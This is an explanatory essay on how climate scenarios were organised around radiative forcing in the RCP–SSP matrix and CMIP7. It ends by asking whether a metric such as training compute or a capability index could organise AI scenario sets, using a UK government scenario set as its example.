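# Whether AI scenarios can be organized around a common metric, as climate scenarios have been around radiative forcing

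## How do climate scenarios combine radiative forcing with stories about society?

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, used for comparison and planning rather than prediction. The method comes from military planning, and businesses adopted it in the early 1960s for decisions with long-term consequences. Climate researchers rely on it heavily because nobody can forecast what the world will emit in 2080. Their standard scenarios combine a physical quantity, radiative forcing, with a story about society. Radiative forcing measures how strongly greenhouse gases and other influences push the climate toward warming. The story describes how many people there are, how rich they are, how well they govern themselves, and what they burn for energy. Researchers use a handful of standard versions of each and arrange the combinations in a table.

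Artificial intelligence (AI) scenarios have no shared table of this kind. Some describe technical progress by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Others use AI capability, the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can carry out. To judge whether a measure like these could organize AI scenarios, we first need to know how radiative forcing organized climate scenarios.

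### What radiative forcing measures

The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat back to space, and in a steady climate the two flows balance. Extra carbon dioxide lets less heat escape. Radiative forcing is the change in this balance caused by greenhouse gases and all other drivers together, measured in watts per square meter (W/m²).

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a stricter definition. It defines forcing as the change in net downward radiation at the tropopause, the upper boundary of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, after the stratosphere above it has adjusted its temperature but with the surface and the air below held at their original temperatures (IPCC, 2007). Because this definition excludes the surface's response, a forcing level does not by itself determine how much warming will follow.

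Because every driver is measured in the same unit, their effects can be added together. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide add to the total, while aerosols, fine particles from burning coal and other sources, mostly subtract from it because they reflect sunlight. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated the human-caused total for 2019 at 2.72 W/m² relative to 1750, with an uncertainty range of 1.96 to 3.48.

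### The wait for the socioeconomic work

Three research communities use the same climate scenarios. The first builds integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use to compute emissions. These models typically divide the world into a dozen or more regions and move forward in steps of about a decade. The second builds climate models, which simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice on thousands of grid cells. An Earth system model is a climate model that also includes ecological and chemical processes, such as the uptake of carbon by oceans and forests. The third studies impacts, such as how a given change in rainfall affects harvests, and how people might adapt.

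The earliest scenarios for climate models needed no account of society. Modelers doubled or quadrupled the carbon dioxide in the model's atmosphere and looked at the result. Later scenarios did include society. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), which the IPCC commissioned in the 1990s, described four families of futures, sorted by whether the world globalizes or splits into regions and whether it puts economic or environmental goals first. None included climate policy. Modeling teams turned these storylines into emissions, climate modelers turned the emissions into climates, and impact researchers then worked from the climates. This sequence made scheduling difficult because each group needed the previous group's results.

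*The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes the long delay between developing the SRES scenarios and using them in climate and impact studies. Work on SRES began in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC's 2001 report could assess the first climate results based on it, but a fuller set of climate scenarios, and the impact studies that used them, had to wait until the 2007 report. That report also included results from a new generation of climate models. Its impact studies therefore used older climate scenarios than its climate chapters did, which made it hard to combine the two when estimating, say, the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

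Moss and colleagues proposed starting in the middle of the chain, by first agreeing on a few pathways of radiative forcing. Climate modelers could then run their models on these pathways right away, while integrated assessment teams worked out which kinds of society could produce them. The IPCC had decided in 2006 to stop commissioning scenarios, so researchers organized the new process themselves.

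The organizers named the agreed courses of greenhouse gas concentrations representative concentration pathways (RCPs). Each is "representative" because many other scenarios would lead to much the same forcing, and a "pathway" because the course over time matters as well as the end point. Each is named for its approximate forcing in 2100: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The organizers reviewed 324 published scenarios. Only 32 met the criteria and came with the necessary data, and from those they picked one for each level. They wanted an even number of pathways because people tend to treat the middle one of an odd number as the best estimate. They also wanted the levels far enough apart for climate models to show distinguishable results.

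The RCPs were good inputs for climate models, but they provided no systematic information about society. Each came from an integrated assessment model with its own assumptions about population, the economy and technology. RCP8.5, for example, came from a group in Austria and RCP4.5 from one in the United States. Subtracting one from the other to estimate the effect of climate policy would have mixed differences in policy with differences in all the other assumptions. Moss and colleagues warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three pathways for this reason.

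### The scenario matrix

van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, filled the gap with a table, the scenario matrix. Its rows are forcing levels. Its columns are shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five standard accounts of population, economy, technology and institutions in this century. A cell is where one level of forcing meets one account of society. In the vocabulary of the framework only a cell can hold a scenario. A row or a column is a pathway, since it covers one component of the future and leaves out the rest.

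The rows represent levels of forcing because forcing connects two kinds of models. Integrated assessment models calculate it from emissions, and Earth system models use it to calculate changes in climate, including temperature. Earth system models produce different temperatures even when the forcing is the same, so temperature would have been a less suitable label for the rows, though a more familiar one.

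The table depends on the assumptions that a single storyline can be combined with several forcing levels and that quite different societies can arrive at a similar level of forcing. If either assumption failed badly, most of the cells would be empty, leaving a diagonal line with one society for each climate.

Van Vuuren and colleagues had some evidence for the second assumption. SRES had already found several socioeconomic scenarios for every forcing level, and a later review of published climate policy scenarios found very little correlation between forcing and assumptions about population or economic growth. A weak correlation is roughly what one would expect in scenarios with climate policy, because a modeler who can assume as much policy as necessary can bring almost any society down to a chosen target. The two axes are therefore independent in large part because of policy. Even then,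 some combinations of society and forcing level have no scenario. For example, a society that moves to clean energy for its own reasons, before any climate policy, may have no consistent way of reaching 8.5 W/m².

The IPCC's 2021 report took its scenario labels from this table, though the climate scenarios of 2026 no longer have forcing levels in their names. In SSP2-4.5, SSP2 is the socioeconomic pathway, a world of middling social and economic trends, and 4.5 is the approximate forcing in 2100, in W/m². SSP1-4.5 would be a greener and more equal world with the same forcing, and SSP2-2.6 would be the SSP2 world with much stronger climate policy.

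Two scenarios in the same row of the matrix have the same forcing level but differ in most other ways. *Gridded emissions and land-use data for 2005–2100* (Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2018) uses a single integrated assessment model to generate 24 scenarios across the matrix, and notes that the 2.6 W/m² scenario under SSP1 differs from the one under SSP2.

### Five societies, sorted by how hard climate change would be for them

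The five SSP storylines are built around two questions that climate researchers want to answer: how hard it would be to cut emissions, and how hard it would be to live with the warming that comes anyway. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) started from these questions in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, a companion to the paper on the matrix, and then looked for societies that would make each task easy or hard. They called the two dimensions challenges to mitigation and challenges to adaptation. The earlier SRES storylines came from the more obvious method of combining two big uncertainties about society.

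Challenges to mitigation have two sources. A society may be heading for high emissions if nobody intervenes, for example because of fast population growth or cheap coal. Or it may lack the technology, money, institutions or political will to reduce those emissions. Challenges to adaptation depend on who is exposed to a hazard, how badly it would hurt them, and what they can do about it. For example, a crowded coastline exposes many people to rising seas, poorly built houses make a storm surge more harmful, and a working public health system makes a heat wave less deadly.

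High and low values on the two dimensions give four corners, and a fifth pathway occupies the middle. O'Neill and colleagues offered these starting points for the stories:

| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation | Starting point for the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Low | Low | Sustainable development at a good pace, less inequality, rapid progress in clean technology |
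| SSP2 | Moderate | Moderate | An intermediate case between SSP1 and SSP3 |
| SSP3 | High | High | A regionalized world with little trade, rapid population growth, slow energy innovation and weak institutions |
| SSP4 | Low | High | Low-carbon technology advances in the main emitting regions, while other regions stay unequal and isolated |
| SSP5 | High | Low | Fast growth on fossil fuels, with heavy investment in people and strong institutions |

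In SSP4, adapting to climate change is hard but cutting emissions is relatively easy, and in SSP5 the reverse is true. SSP5 is a rich, well-run world with an enormous emissions problem, so it would not fit on a single scale from "good future" to "bad future".

An SSP is a story plus some numbers, chiefly for population and economic growth. It leaves out emissions, which the integrated assessment models compute afterwards, as well as climate change and any new climate policy. O'Neill and colleagues concede that leaving out the last two may make an SSP implausible as a picture of the future, but they did so deliberately. A storyline that already included a carbon tax could not serve as the baseline for measuring the tax's effects, and one that included flood damage from a warmer climate would fit only one row of the table.

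### From a storyline to a chosen forcing level

Without climate policy, each storyline leads to its own forcing level. In the model that Fujimori and colleagues used, SSP2 ends up at roughly 7.0 W/m². To fill the SSP2-4.5 cell, a modeler has to lower forcing by about 2.5 W/m², and nothing in the storyline would cause that reduction.

A third component, shared climate policy assumptions, closes the gap. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*. These assumptions cover the goals of climate policy, the instruments governments use, and the obstacles they meet. The goals overlap with the row of the matrix, since choosing 4.5 W/m² already sets a long-term target. Kriegler and colleagues therefore also define a reduced version, which leaves out the target but still specifies which countries take part and from what year, whether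 they tax carbon or regulate it, and whether the policies cover forests and farmland.

Suppose two teams model SSP2-4.5. One assumes a single worldwide carbon price that starts soon and covers every sector. The other assumes that regions join late, one by one, and that land use is exempt. Both reach 4.5 W/m² from the same assumptions about society, but their cost estimates are not comparable because the second team's policies exclude many of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. For some targets, the second team may find no solution. Policy assumptions are therefore a third axis, less visible than the other two because the label "SSP2-4.5" does not specify them.

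Climate policy assumptions also have to fit the storyline. Rival blocs that barely trade with one another, as in SSP3, can hardly run a global carbon market. The line between storyline and climate policy is sometimes blurry. A government might require more renewable electricity because it worries about the climate or about imported gas. Kriegler and colleagues propose asking whether the government would adopt the rule, at the same strictness, if there were no climate policy. If it would, the rule belongs to the SSP. Any tightening for the sake of the climate belongs to the policy assumptions. They admit that some cases will require judgment.

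### What 4.5 W/m² means in gas and in degrees

For carbon dioxide alone, a short formula links concentration to forcing. The IPCC's *Working Group I* listed it in the assessment report of 2001:

F = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here F is the forcing in W/m², C is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million (ppm), C₀ is the starting concentration, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the concentration doubles from 280 ppm, about the level before industrialization, to 560 ppm, then C/C₀ is 2, the logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and F is 3.7 W/m². Because of the logarithm, adding another 3.7 W/m² takes another doubling, to 1,120 ppm.

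To find the concentration that belongs to a given forcing, turn the formula around:

C = C₀ × exp(F / 5.35)

For 4.5 W/m² this gives 280 × exp(0.841), or about 650 ppm. The same sum for all four RCPs comes close to the concentrations that van Vuuren and colleagues list for 2100:

| Pathway | Forcing (W/m²) | CO₂ from the formula (ppm) | Published CO₂ equivalent (ppm) | Forcing in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
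| RCP2.6 | 2.6 | 455 | 450 | Declining |
| RCP4.5 | 4.5 | 649 | 650 | Stabilizing |
| RCP6.0 | 6.0 | 859 | 850 | Stabilizing |
| RCP8.5 | 8.5 | 1,371 | 1,350 | Rising |

The concentration is given in "CO₂ equivalent" because the real atmosphere would hold a mixture. A forcing of 4.5 W/m² could come from 650 ppm of carbon dioxide alone, or from less carbon dioxide plus other gases. At 530 ppm of carbon dioxide, for example, the formula gives 3.4 W/m², so methane, nitrous oxide and the other gases, minus the cooling from aerosols, would have to supply the remaining 1.1 W/m².

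The formula is a good approximation over the range that matters here. Etminan (2016) derived more exact expressions, which agree with the IPCC's figure to within 1% for the carbon dioxide that accumulated between 1750 and 2011. At 2,000 ppm, they give about 10% more forcing than the simple formula. The IPCC has also revised its estimate of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2001, *Working Group I* lowered it from 4.37 to 3.7 W/m², mainly because the older formula had not properly allowed for temperature changes in the stratosphere. The current figure is 3.93 W/m², on a broader definition that also counts quick adjustments in the lower atmosphere.

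Getting from forcing to warming takes one more number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity: how far the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. The IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021, and a likely range from 2.5 to 4°C. If warming grows in proportion to forcing, which is a fair approximation at these levels, then

eventual warming = sensitivity × (F / 3.7)

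and 4.5 W/m² leads to 3 × 4.5 / 3.7, or about 3.6°C. At the two ends of the likely range the answer is 3.0°C and 4.9°C. A single row of the matrix thus covers a span of almost two degrees, all of it from uncertainty about the climate and none from uncertainty about society.

These are the temperatures reached once the oceans have fully warmed in response to the forcing, which takes centuries. Under SSP2-4.5, the IPCC expects the last two decades of this century to be 2.7°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and very likely between 2.1 and 3.5°C warmer.

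### What could take the place of forcing for AI

An AI version of the matrix would keep the general layout, with societal storylines as columns and technical trajectories as rows. The storylines would cover institutions, adoption, distribution, politics and international relations. The trajectories would describe AI progress over time, separately from how society responds to it. The columns look easier to write, since the SSPs show how one might do it. The rows need a common metric, a single number that can be used to order all the scenarios in a set and to connect separate models.

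AI scenarios have four obvious candidates for a common metric. Training compute is the simplest to define. Effective compute multiplies training compute by a factor for how much algorithms have improved since a reference date. A capability index combines a system's results on many tests into a single score. The share of work done by AI measures the technology's role in the economy. A climate modeler can use the 4.5 in SSP2-4.5 without knowing anything about the society the scenario describes. It is an open question which of the AI metrics, if any, an economist or a security analyst could use in the same way.

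## What made one number enough for climate, and where did it fall short?

Forcing could label the rows of the climate matrix because of a combination of facts about the atmosphere and decisions by modelers. The framework papers never list these in one place, so the five conditions below are inferred from what those papers assume, and someone else might divide them differently. A common metric for AI scenarios would have to meet the same five conditions.

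1. Additivity: different causes add up in a single unit.
2. Sufficiency: effects depend on the level of the metric and not on what produced that level.
3. Many routes: very different societies can reach the same level.
4. Weak feedback: within the period studied, the effects of a given level do little to change that level.
5. Available models: there are models that take the metric as input and compute something people want to know.

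Additivity is the criterion that forcing comes closest to fully meeting, since every driver counts toward one total in W/m². RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, reach a similar total with different mixtures of drivers. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), a guide for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Hausfather points out that RCP8.5 had lower carbon dioxide emissions than SSP5-8.5 but considerably more methane and nitrous oxide.

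The total depends on the model used to compute it. Climate models differ in how they treat the absorption of radiation by gases, so the same concentrations produce somewhat different forcing in each. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) collects the figures for the two 8.5 scenarios. The database of integrated assessment results lists forcing in 2100 as 8.4 W/m² for RCP8.5 and 8.7 for SSP5-8.5. Most climate models reach about 8.9 for SSP5-8.5, but one, EC-Earth3-Veg, gives 9.2 for that scenario and only 7.8 for RCP8.5. That gap of 1.4 W/m², between two scenarios with the same number in their names, is nearly as large as the difference between RCP4.5 and RCP6.0. Sarofim and colleagues still consider forcing the best available measure of how a whole set of concentrations affects the climate.

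### Equal forcing, unequal warming

Sufficiency matters most in practice because Earth system models take so much computing time that modeling groups can run only a few scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the newest climate scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Their explicit premise is that climate projections for one pathway of global forcing also serve for other combinations of emissions and land use with similar forcing. A researcher studying harvests under SSP1 can then use rainfall from a simulation based on SSP2 emissions. They write that the evidence for this premise is limited but supports it.

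The premise is only approximately true. *Efficacy of climate forcings* (Hansen et al., 2005) used a global climate model to compare the warming from different agents. It defined an agent's efficacy as the change in global temperature for each W/m² it contributes, relative to the same figure for carbon dioxide, whose efficacy is therefore 100%. Methane's efficacy was about 110%, compared with about 78% for black carbon (soot) from fossil fuels and about 58% for black carbon from burning vegetation. Methane also increases ozone in the lower atmosphere and water vapor in the stratosphere. Including these effects raises its efficacy to about 145%.

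According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), efficacy depends mainly on where a forcing acts and which feedbacks it sets off. For instance, a forcing over snow can melt some of it, exposing darker ground that absorbs more sunlight.

Differences in efficacy change the warming in a row of the matrix much less than uncertainty about climate sensitivity does. If methane, with an efficacy of 110%, supplies 0.5 of a 4.5 W/m² total and carbon dioxide supplies the rest, the warming is equivalent to that from 4.0 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 4.55 W/m² of carbon dioxide. At a climate sensitivity of 3°C, this adds about 0.04°C in the long run compared with a total made up entirely of carbon dioxide. If soot from burning vegetation supplies the 0.5 W/m² instead, the equivalent is 4.29 W/m², and the planet ends up about 0.17°C cooler than with carbon dioxide alone. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity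 alone spreads the warming in the same row over almost 2°C. Forcing works as a label largely because carbon dioxide dominates the total, and agents with a different efficacy make up only a small share.

Modelers could correct the metric by multiplying each forcing by its efficacy before adding them. Hansen and colleagues call the result effective forcing. They acknowledge that finding the efficacies requires running a climate model first, which makes the number more dependent on the model. For black carbon, studies disagreed even about the direction of the correction. The IPCC report cites two that found an efficacy of about 0.7 and another that found 1.3. A plain sum in W/m² leaves out these differences, but modeling teams can agree on it before they run anything.

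A single global number also leaves out where the forcing occurs. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its effect on the climate doesn't depend on which country emitted it. Aerosols mostly stay near their sources, and clearing a forest changes the surface only where the trees stood. Van Vuuren and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that single-model studies find regional effects from the location of aerosols and land-use change, but that these effects differ between models, with no robust signal across many of them. This is a fair reason to ignore location when designing a handful of global scenarios. It is weaker evidence that location doesn't matter, because disagreement between models about the effect doesn't show that it is zero.

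The gap has also widened. In all the RCPs, countries tighten their air pollution standards as they grow richer, but the SSPs include worlds where they do so slowly or fail to. Two scenarios in the same row can therefore have quite different amounts of haze over the same city.

Radiative forcing was enough to describe the climate but never enough to describe harm to people, which depends on much else. The scenario matrix therefore has columns for different societies as well as rows for forcing levels. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020), a review of how researchers had used the matrix, cites projections in which the world's exposure to climate risks across several sectors roughly doubles between 1.5 and 2.0°C of warming and doubles again by 3.0°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure is 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3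 than in SSP1, so the choice of society can matter more than the choice of forcing level.

### Cells that nobody could fill

The matrix also works only if very different societies can reach the same forcing. Sarofim and colleagues give the two 8.5 scenarios as an example. RCP8.5 assumes high population growth, low income growth and only modest gains in energy efficiency, while SSP5-8.5 assumes low population growth and high income growth. Both societies burn enough fossil fuel to reach the top of the forcing range.

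There are fewer routes near the edges of the table. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren et al., 2017) used six integrated assessment models to fill the cells, first running each society without new climate policy. SSP1 ended the century at about 5 W/m², the standard version of SSP2 at 6.5, and the standard version of SSP3 at 7.2. The models agreed that only SSP5 reached 8.5. Climate policy can lower a society's forcing but not raise it, so the top row was empty in the other four columns.

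This was inconvenient for research on impacts, because the set combined the most extreme climate only with SSP5, which describes a society well equipped to handle it. Riahi and colleagues suggested adding a version of SSP3 with faster economic growth, hoping its emissions would be high enough to combine high forcing with high vulnerability.

No model could bring SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m². One model also failed to reach that level from SSP5, though the others that tried succeeded. A model run is called "infeasible" when the model runs out of ways to cut emissions, reaches a limit on how fast a technology can spread, or needs a carbon price so high that its equations have no solution. Riahi and colleagues interpret such failures as a sign of technical or economic risk. The failures do not prove that a real SSP3 world would miss the target, nor does a successful run show that a real government would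 carry out the plan.

The SSP3 cell is empty partly because of the climate policy assumed for that society. Climate policy in the models varied across the five societies. In SSP3, poorer countries joined the global effort only between 2030 and 2050, and policy barely covered emissions from land. Riahi and colleagues chose each society's policy assumptions chiefly to reinforce how hard mitigation was meant to be in that society. A prompt worldwide carbon price might fill the empty cell.

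Even the cells that models could fill differed widely in the carbon price they required. The average price needed over the century to reach 2.6 W/m², discounted to its present value, was about $9 per ton of carbon dioxide in the standard version of SSP1 and about $25 in the standard version of SSP5. The highest figure from any model was above $100.

O'Neill and colleagues counted more than 700 studies that paired an SSP with an RCP, and found that many used combinations that were unlikely according to the models. Some of these pairings were harmless, for instance when a study looked only at the next few decades or used only the SSP's population figures. Still, researchers can pick an implausible combination from the table as easily as a plausible one.

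### Damage that leaves the economy untouched

The standard scenarios leave out two feedbacks through which warming can change the level of forcing. Warming can harm farms, factories and people, which changes what they emit. It can also change how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb, and therefore how much stays in the air.

In 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues again kept the economic feedback out by asking the integrated assessment teams to omit every effect of climate change on agriculture, energy use, economic growth and biodiversity. One reason is that impact researchers will use the climate simulations to compute damage, which would be counted twice if the emissions already reflected it. The other is that integrated assessment models cover only some impacts, in little detail, so including them would give a partial and rather arbitrary picture.

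Both are good reasons, but neither shows that feedback through the economy is weak, which the framework assumes. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that their scenarios are plausible only if climate change is assumed to have no impacts, and that this assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios. They leave later research to test whether including impacts would substantially change emissions.

The storylines do include climate impacts, as a motive for policy. In one of the new scenarios, resistance to climate policy fades partly because people see more damage around them. In another, the damage people have seen by mid-century could prompt late and drastic emissions cuts. Climate change therefore influences policy in these scenarios but does not reduce harvests. This inconsistency doesn't affect climate models, which use only the resulting emissions and land use, but it matters to anyone who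 wants a complete account of a possible future.

The assumption is easier to defend for the next few decades than for the whole century. Economies take time to change course, so any effect of warming on emissions will show up late in the forcing. In the analysis by Sarofim and colleagues, uncertainty about how the climate works is at first the main source of the range in forcing. By 2050, emissions at the 95th percentile are six times those at the 5th, and uncertainty about emissions has become the main source.

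### Seven scenarios without a forcing level

Every six to seven years, climate modeling groups run the same set of experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the results feed into the IPCC's assessments. For the seventh round, CMIP7, the organizers replaced the scenarios with a new set, none of which has a forcing level in its name. The design appeared in April 2026 and the emissions data on September 1.

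Several integrated assessment teams produced versions of each scenario, and the organizers picked one as the standard for climate modelers. Hausfather lists the society behind each standard version and estimates the warming with a simple climate model, FaIR:

| Scenario | Society | Emissions path | Net CO₂ in 2100 (billion tons a year) | Warming in 2100 (°C, with 5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
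| High | SSP3 | As high as plausible, with a rollback of climate policy | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | SSP2 | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
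| Very Low | SSP1 | As little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | More overshoot, then large removals of CO₂ | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The new names describe how a scenario changes over time, which a forcing level for 2100 captures poorly. Medium and High-to-Low end the century within 0.1°C of each other, but in 2100 the Medium world still emits 34 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year and keeps warming, while the High-to-Low world no longer adds any. Very Low and Low-to-Negative are equally close in temperature, yet Low-to-Negative must remove 2,360 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, compared with 655 billion in Very Low. O'Neill and colleagues noted in 2020 that forcing targets were poorly suited to questions about peak warming.

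The organizers also dropped the scenarios without climate policy, which had been the starting point for each SSP, and lowered the top of the range. They think the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. The High scenario is meant to explore the upper limit of what could still happen, not to forecast business as usual.

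Because the top of the range is lower, more than one kind of society can reach it. The modeling teams tried High with both SSP3 and SSP5 and got reasonably similar emissions, with SSP5 often slightly higher. They chose SSP3 because a divided world with weak adaptation is more interesting for research on impacts. This partly provides the hot and vulnerable combination that Riahi and colleagues had missed. The teams had much less choice for High-to-Low. They used SSP5 because cutting emissions from a very high level to net zero in half a century takes advanced technology and strong international institutions.

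Van Vuuren and colleagues call all the storylines illustrative because many other societies could produce similar emissions and land use. They intend for researchers to combine the climate results with storylines about those other societies too.

### Why modelers stopped fixing the concentrations

Modelers gave Earth system models the concentration of each greenhouse gas, along with data on aerosols and land use, and the models calculated the forcing from their physics. The number in a scenario's name, such as 4.5 W/m², summarized these inputs, but no Earth system model took it as an input. Through these inputs, forcing does meet the condition of having available models, and many groups run those models in a coordinated way.

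Fixed concentrations, however, hid uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and forests will absorb in a warmer world. In earlier rounds, a simple climate model converted each scenario's emissions into concentrations once, and every Earth system model received the same carbon dioxide curve. A model in which forests dry out and take up less carbon therefore got the same concentrations as one in which they flourish.

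The formula for carbon dioxide forcing gives a rough estimate of how much uncertainty about where the carbon goes affects warming. The Medium scenario emits about 2,814 billion tons of carbon dioxide, net, between 2024 and 2100, and roughly 7.8 billion tons in the air raise the concentration by 1 ppm. Suppose 45% of the emissions stay in the air in one model and 55% in another. Starting from 425 ppm, the first model reaches about 587 ppm and the second about 623 ppm. The difference in forcing is 5.35 × ln(623 / 587), or about 0.3 W/m², which leads to roughly a quarter of a degree of warming in the long run. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention that two scenarios may need to differ by 0.25 to 0.3°C for climate models to produce distinguishable results, so in this example the uncertainty about where the carbon goes is as large as the step from one scenario to the next.

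Earth system models with their own carbon cycle will therefore run most of the new scenarios from carbon dioxide emissions and calculate the concentration. This is also a fairer test of plans that rely on planting trees, because a failed forest leaves more carbon in the simulated atmosphere. If the concentration were fixed in advance, it would stay the same whether the new forests grew well or burned down.

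The change covers only carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and the halocarbons still enter as fixed concentrations. Models without a carbon cycle are still given a carbon dioxide curve, so their results will probably span a narrower range. A model that computes its own carbon dioxide can also drift from the concentrations measured in the past. The organizers decided not to correct this drift and asked groups to report it. They also want each group that works from emissions to run the Medium scenario again with fixed concentrations, to show how much of the spread comes from the carbon cycle.

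The same scenario now leads to different levels of forcing in different models, so a forcing level is a poor name for a scenario, whether or not the public finds W/m² easy to understand.

### What a single scale allows

Radiative forcing still has one advantage over storylines and emissions paths. It puts every possible future on a single ordered scale, which lets researchers assign probabilities.

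Sarofim and colleagues did this on a large scale. They began with 10,000 equally likely emissions scenarios, which the research institute Resources for the Future had built from experts' estimates of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They then ran each one through 1,001 versions of the FaIR model, all consistent with the historical record but with different assumptions about the climate. The result was a little over ten million futures. The median forcing in 2100 was 5.1 W/m², with a range from 3.3 to 7.1 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. They could also give the chance of passing each of the familiar levels:

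| Forcing level (W/m²) | Chance of exceeding it in 2100 | Chance of exceeding it in 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 99% | 95% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% |
| 6.0 | 25% | 37% |
| 7.0 | 7.2% | 22% |
| 8.5 | 0.53% | 6.9% |

Nobody could make such a table for the SSPs, since "more than SSP3" has no meaning. But a single scale leaves out other differences between scenarios. The 68% for 4.5 W/m² covers both rich and poor worlds, and both strict and lax climate policy, because the experts included their guesses about future policy in their estimates. CMIP7's organizers gave their scenarios no probabilities because, they argued, such estimates require subjective choices that researchers do not widely share.

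The percentages are only as reliable as the experts who supplied them. Sarofim and colleagues mention another probabilistic study whose median emissions in 2100 were almost double theirs. Their climate model also leaves out the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. They advise some skepticism, especially about the tails of the distribution.

Their comparison of emissions with forcing is more robust, and it bears directly on the redesign. The chance that annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 exceed those of SSP5-8.5 was 0.03%, while the chance that forcing exceeds 8.5 W/m² was more than fifteen times as high. Forcing can be high because people emit a lot, or because the carbon cycle and methane respond to more moderate emissions in ways that add to forcing. For this reason, and because forcing may keep rising after 2100, Sarofim and colleagues wanted an 8.5 scenario in CMIP7. The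 organizers decided against it, arguing mainly from emissions. The two positions are compatible, because an emissions path can be implausible while the forcing once associated with it remains a small risk. Naming scenarios by emissions makes that risk harder to see, although runs with an active carbon cycle should show some of it in the spread of results.

### Is the matrix still there?

The redesign seems to abandon the matrix. The scenario names no longer include forcing levels, and the starting points without climate policy are gone. Each of the seven scenarios is paired with only one society, so they form a list rather than a table.

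The rule that made the matrix useful has survived, however. Van Vuuren and colleagues still want researchers to combine the climate from one scenario with a different society, provided that global forcing is similar. They have also asked integrated assessment teams for variants with other socioeconomic assumptions, which would fill in more of the cells. The organizers kept the matrix's structure but changed the point at which climate models enter the chain and stopped naming scenarios by their forcing. Researchers still use forcing to check whether one scenario's results can be used elsewhere.

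The role of policy has changed more fundamentally. In the old matrix, policy was whatever it took to bring a society to the forcing level of a given row. Some of the new scenarios are defined partly by policy, and Medium means that the policies of 2025 continue. Suppose a researcher wants to combine Medium with the greener society of SSP1. If the policies stay the same, SSP1 emits less than SSP2 did, and the existing climate simulations no longer fit. If the emissions stay the same, the policies have to be weaker than those of 2025, and the name is misleading. The researcher can reuse the simulations only if "Medium" refers to the emissions and their forcing, so a physical quantity still has to be held fixed.

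For AI scenarios, this rule about reuse is a better model than the old names. A metric would meet it if an economist or a security analyst could take results worked out for one imagined society and apply them to another with the same measured level of AI. Such a metric could organize a set of scenarios without appearing in their titles.

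## How do AI scenario sets describe technical progress now?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the climate matrix for AI, but several existing scenario sets do part of what the matrix does. They describe technical progress in words, grading it by how AI compares with people or by whether progress speeds up or slows down. A few keep that description separate enough from their description of society that others could reuse it.

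The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the scenario set closest to a matrix. Its five scenarios, which officials can use to test policies, follow three technological trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in the lowest trajectory, matches most people at most of these tasks in the middle one, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them in the highest.

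Capability is one of six uncertainties that the office scores from 1 to 5. The others are distribution (how many companies and countries develop the most advanced AI, and who can use it), security (whether AI stays under control and out of criminal hands), adoption, labor displacement and global cooperation. A high score means a good outcome for security and cooperation but a bad one for labor displacement, where 5 means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

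| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the office wrote scenarios for five. It developed its method for its 2023 set, which had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, or 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office kept the method, rewrote the scenarios, and separated labor displacement from adoption, because a single score had combined how widely people use AI with its effect on their jobs.

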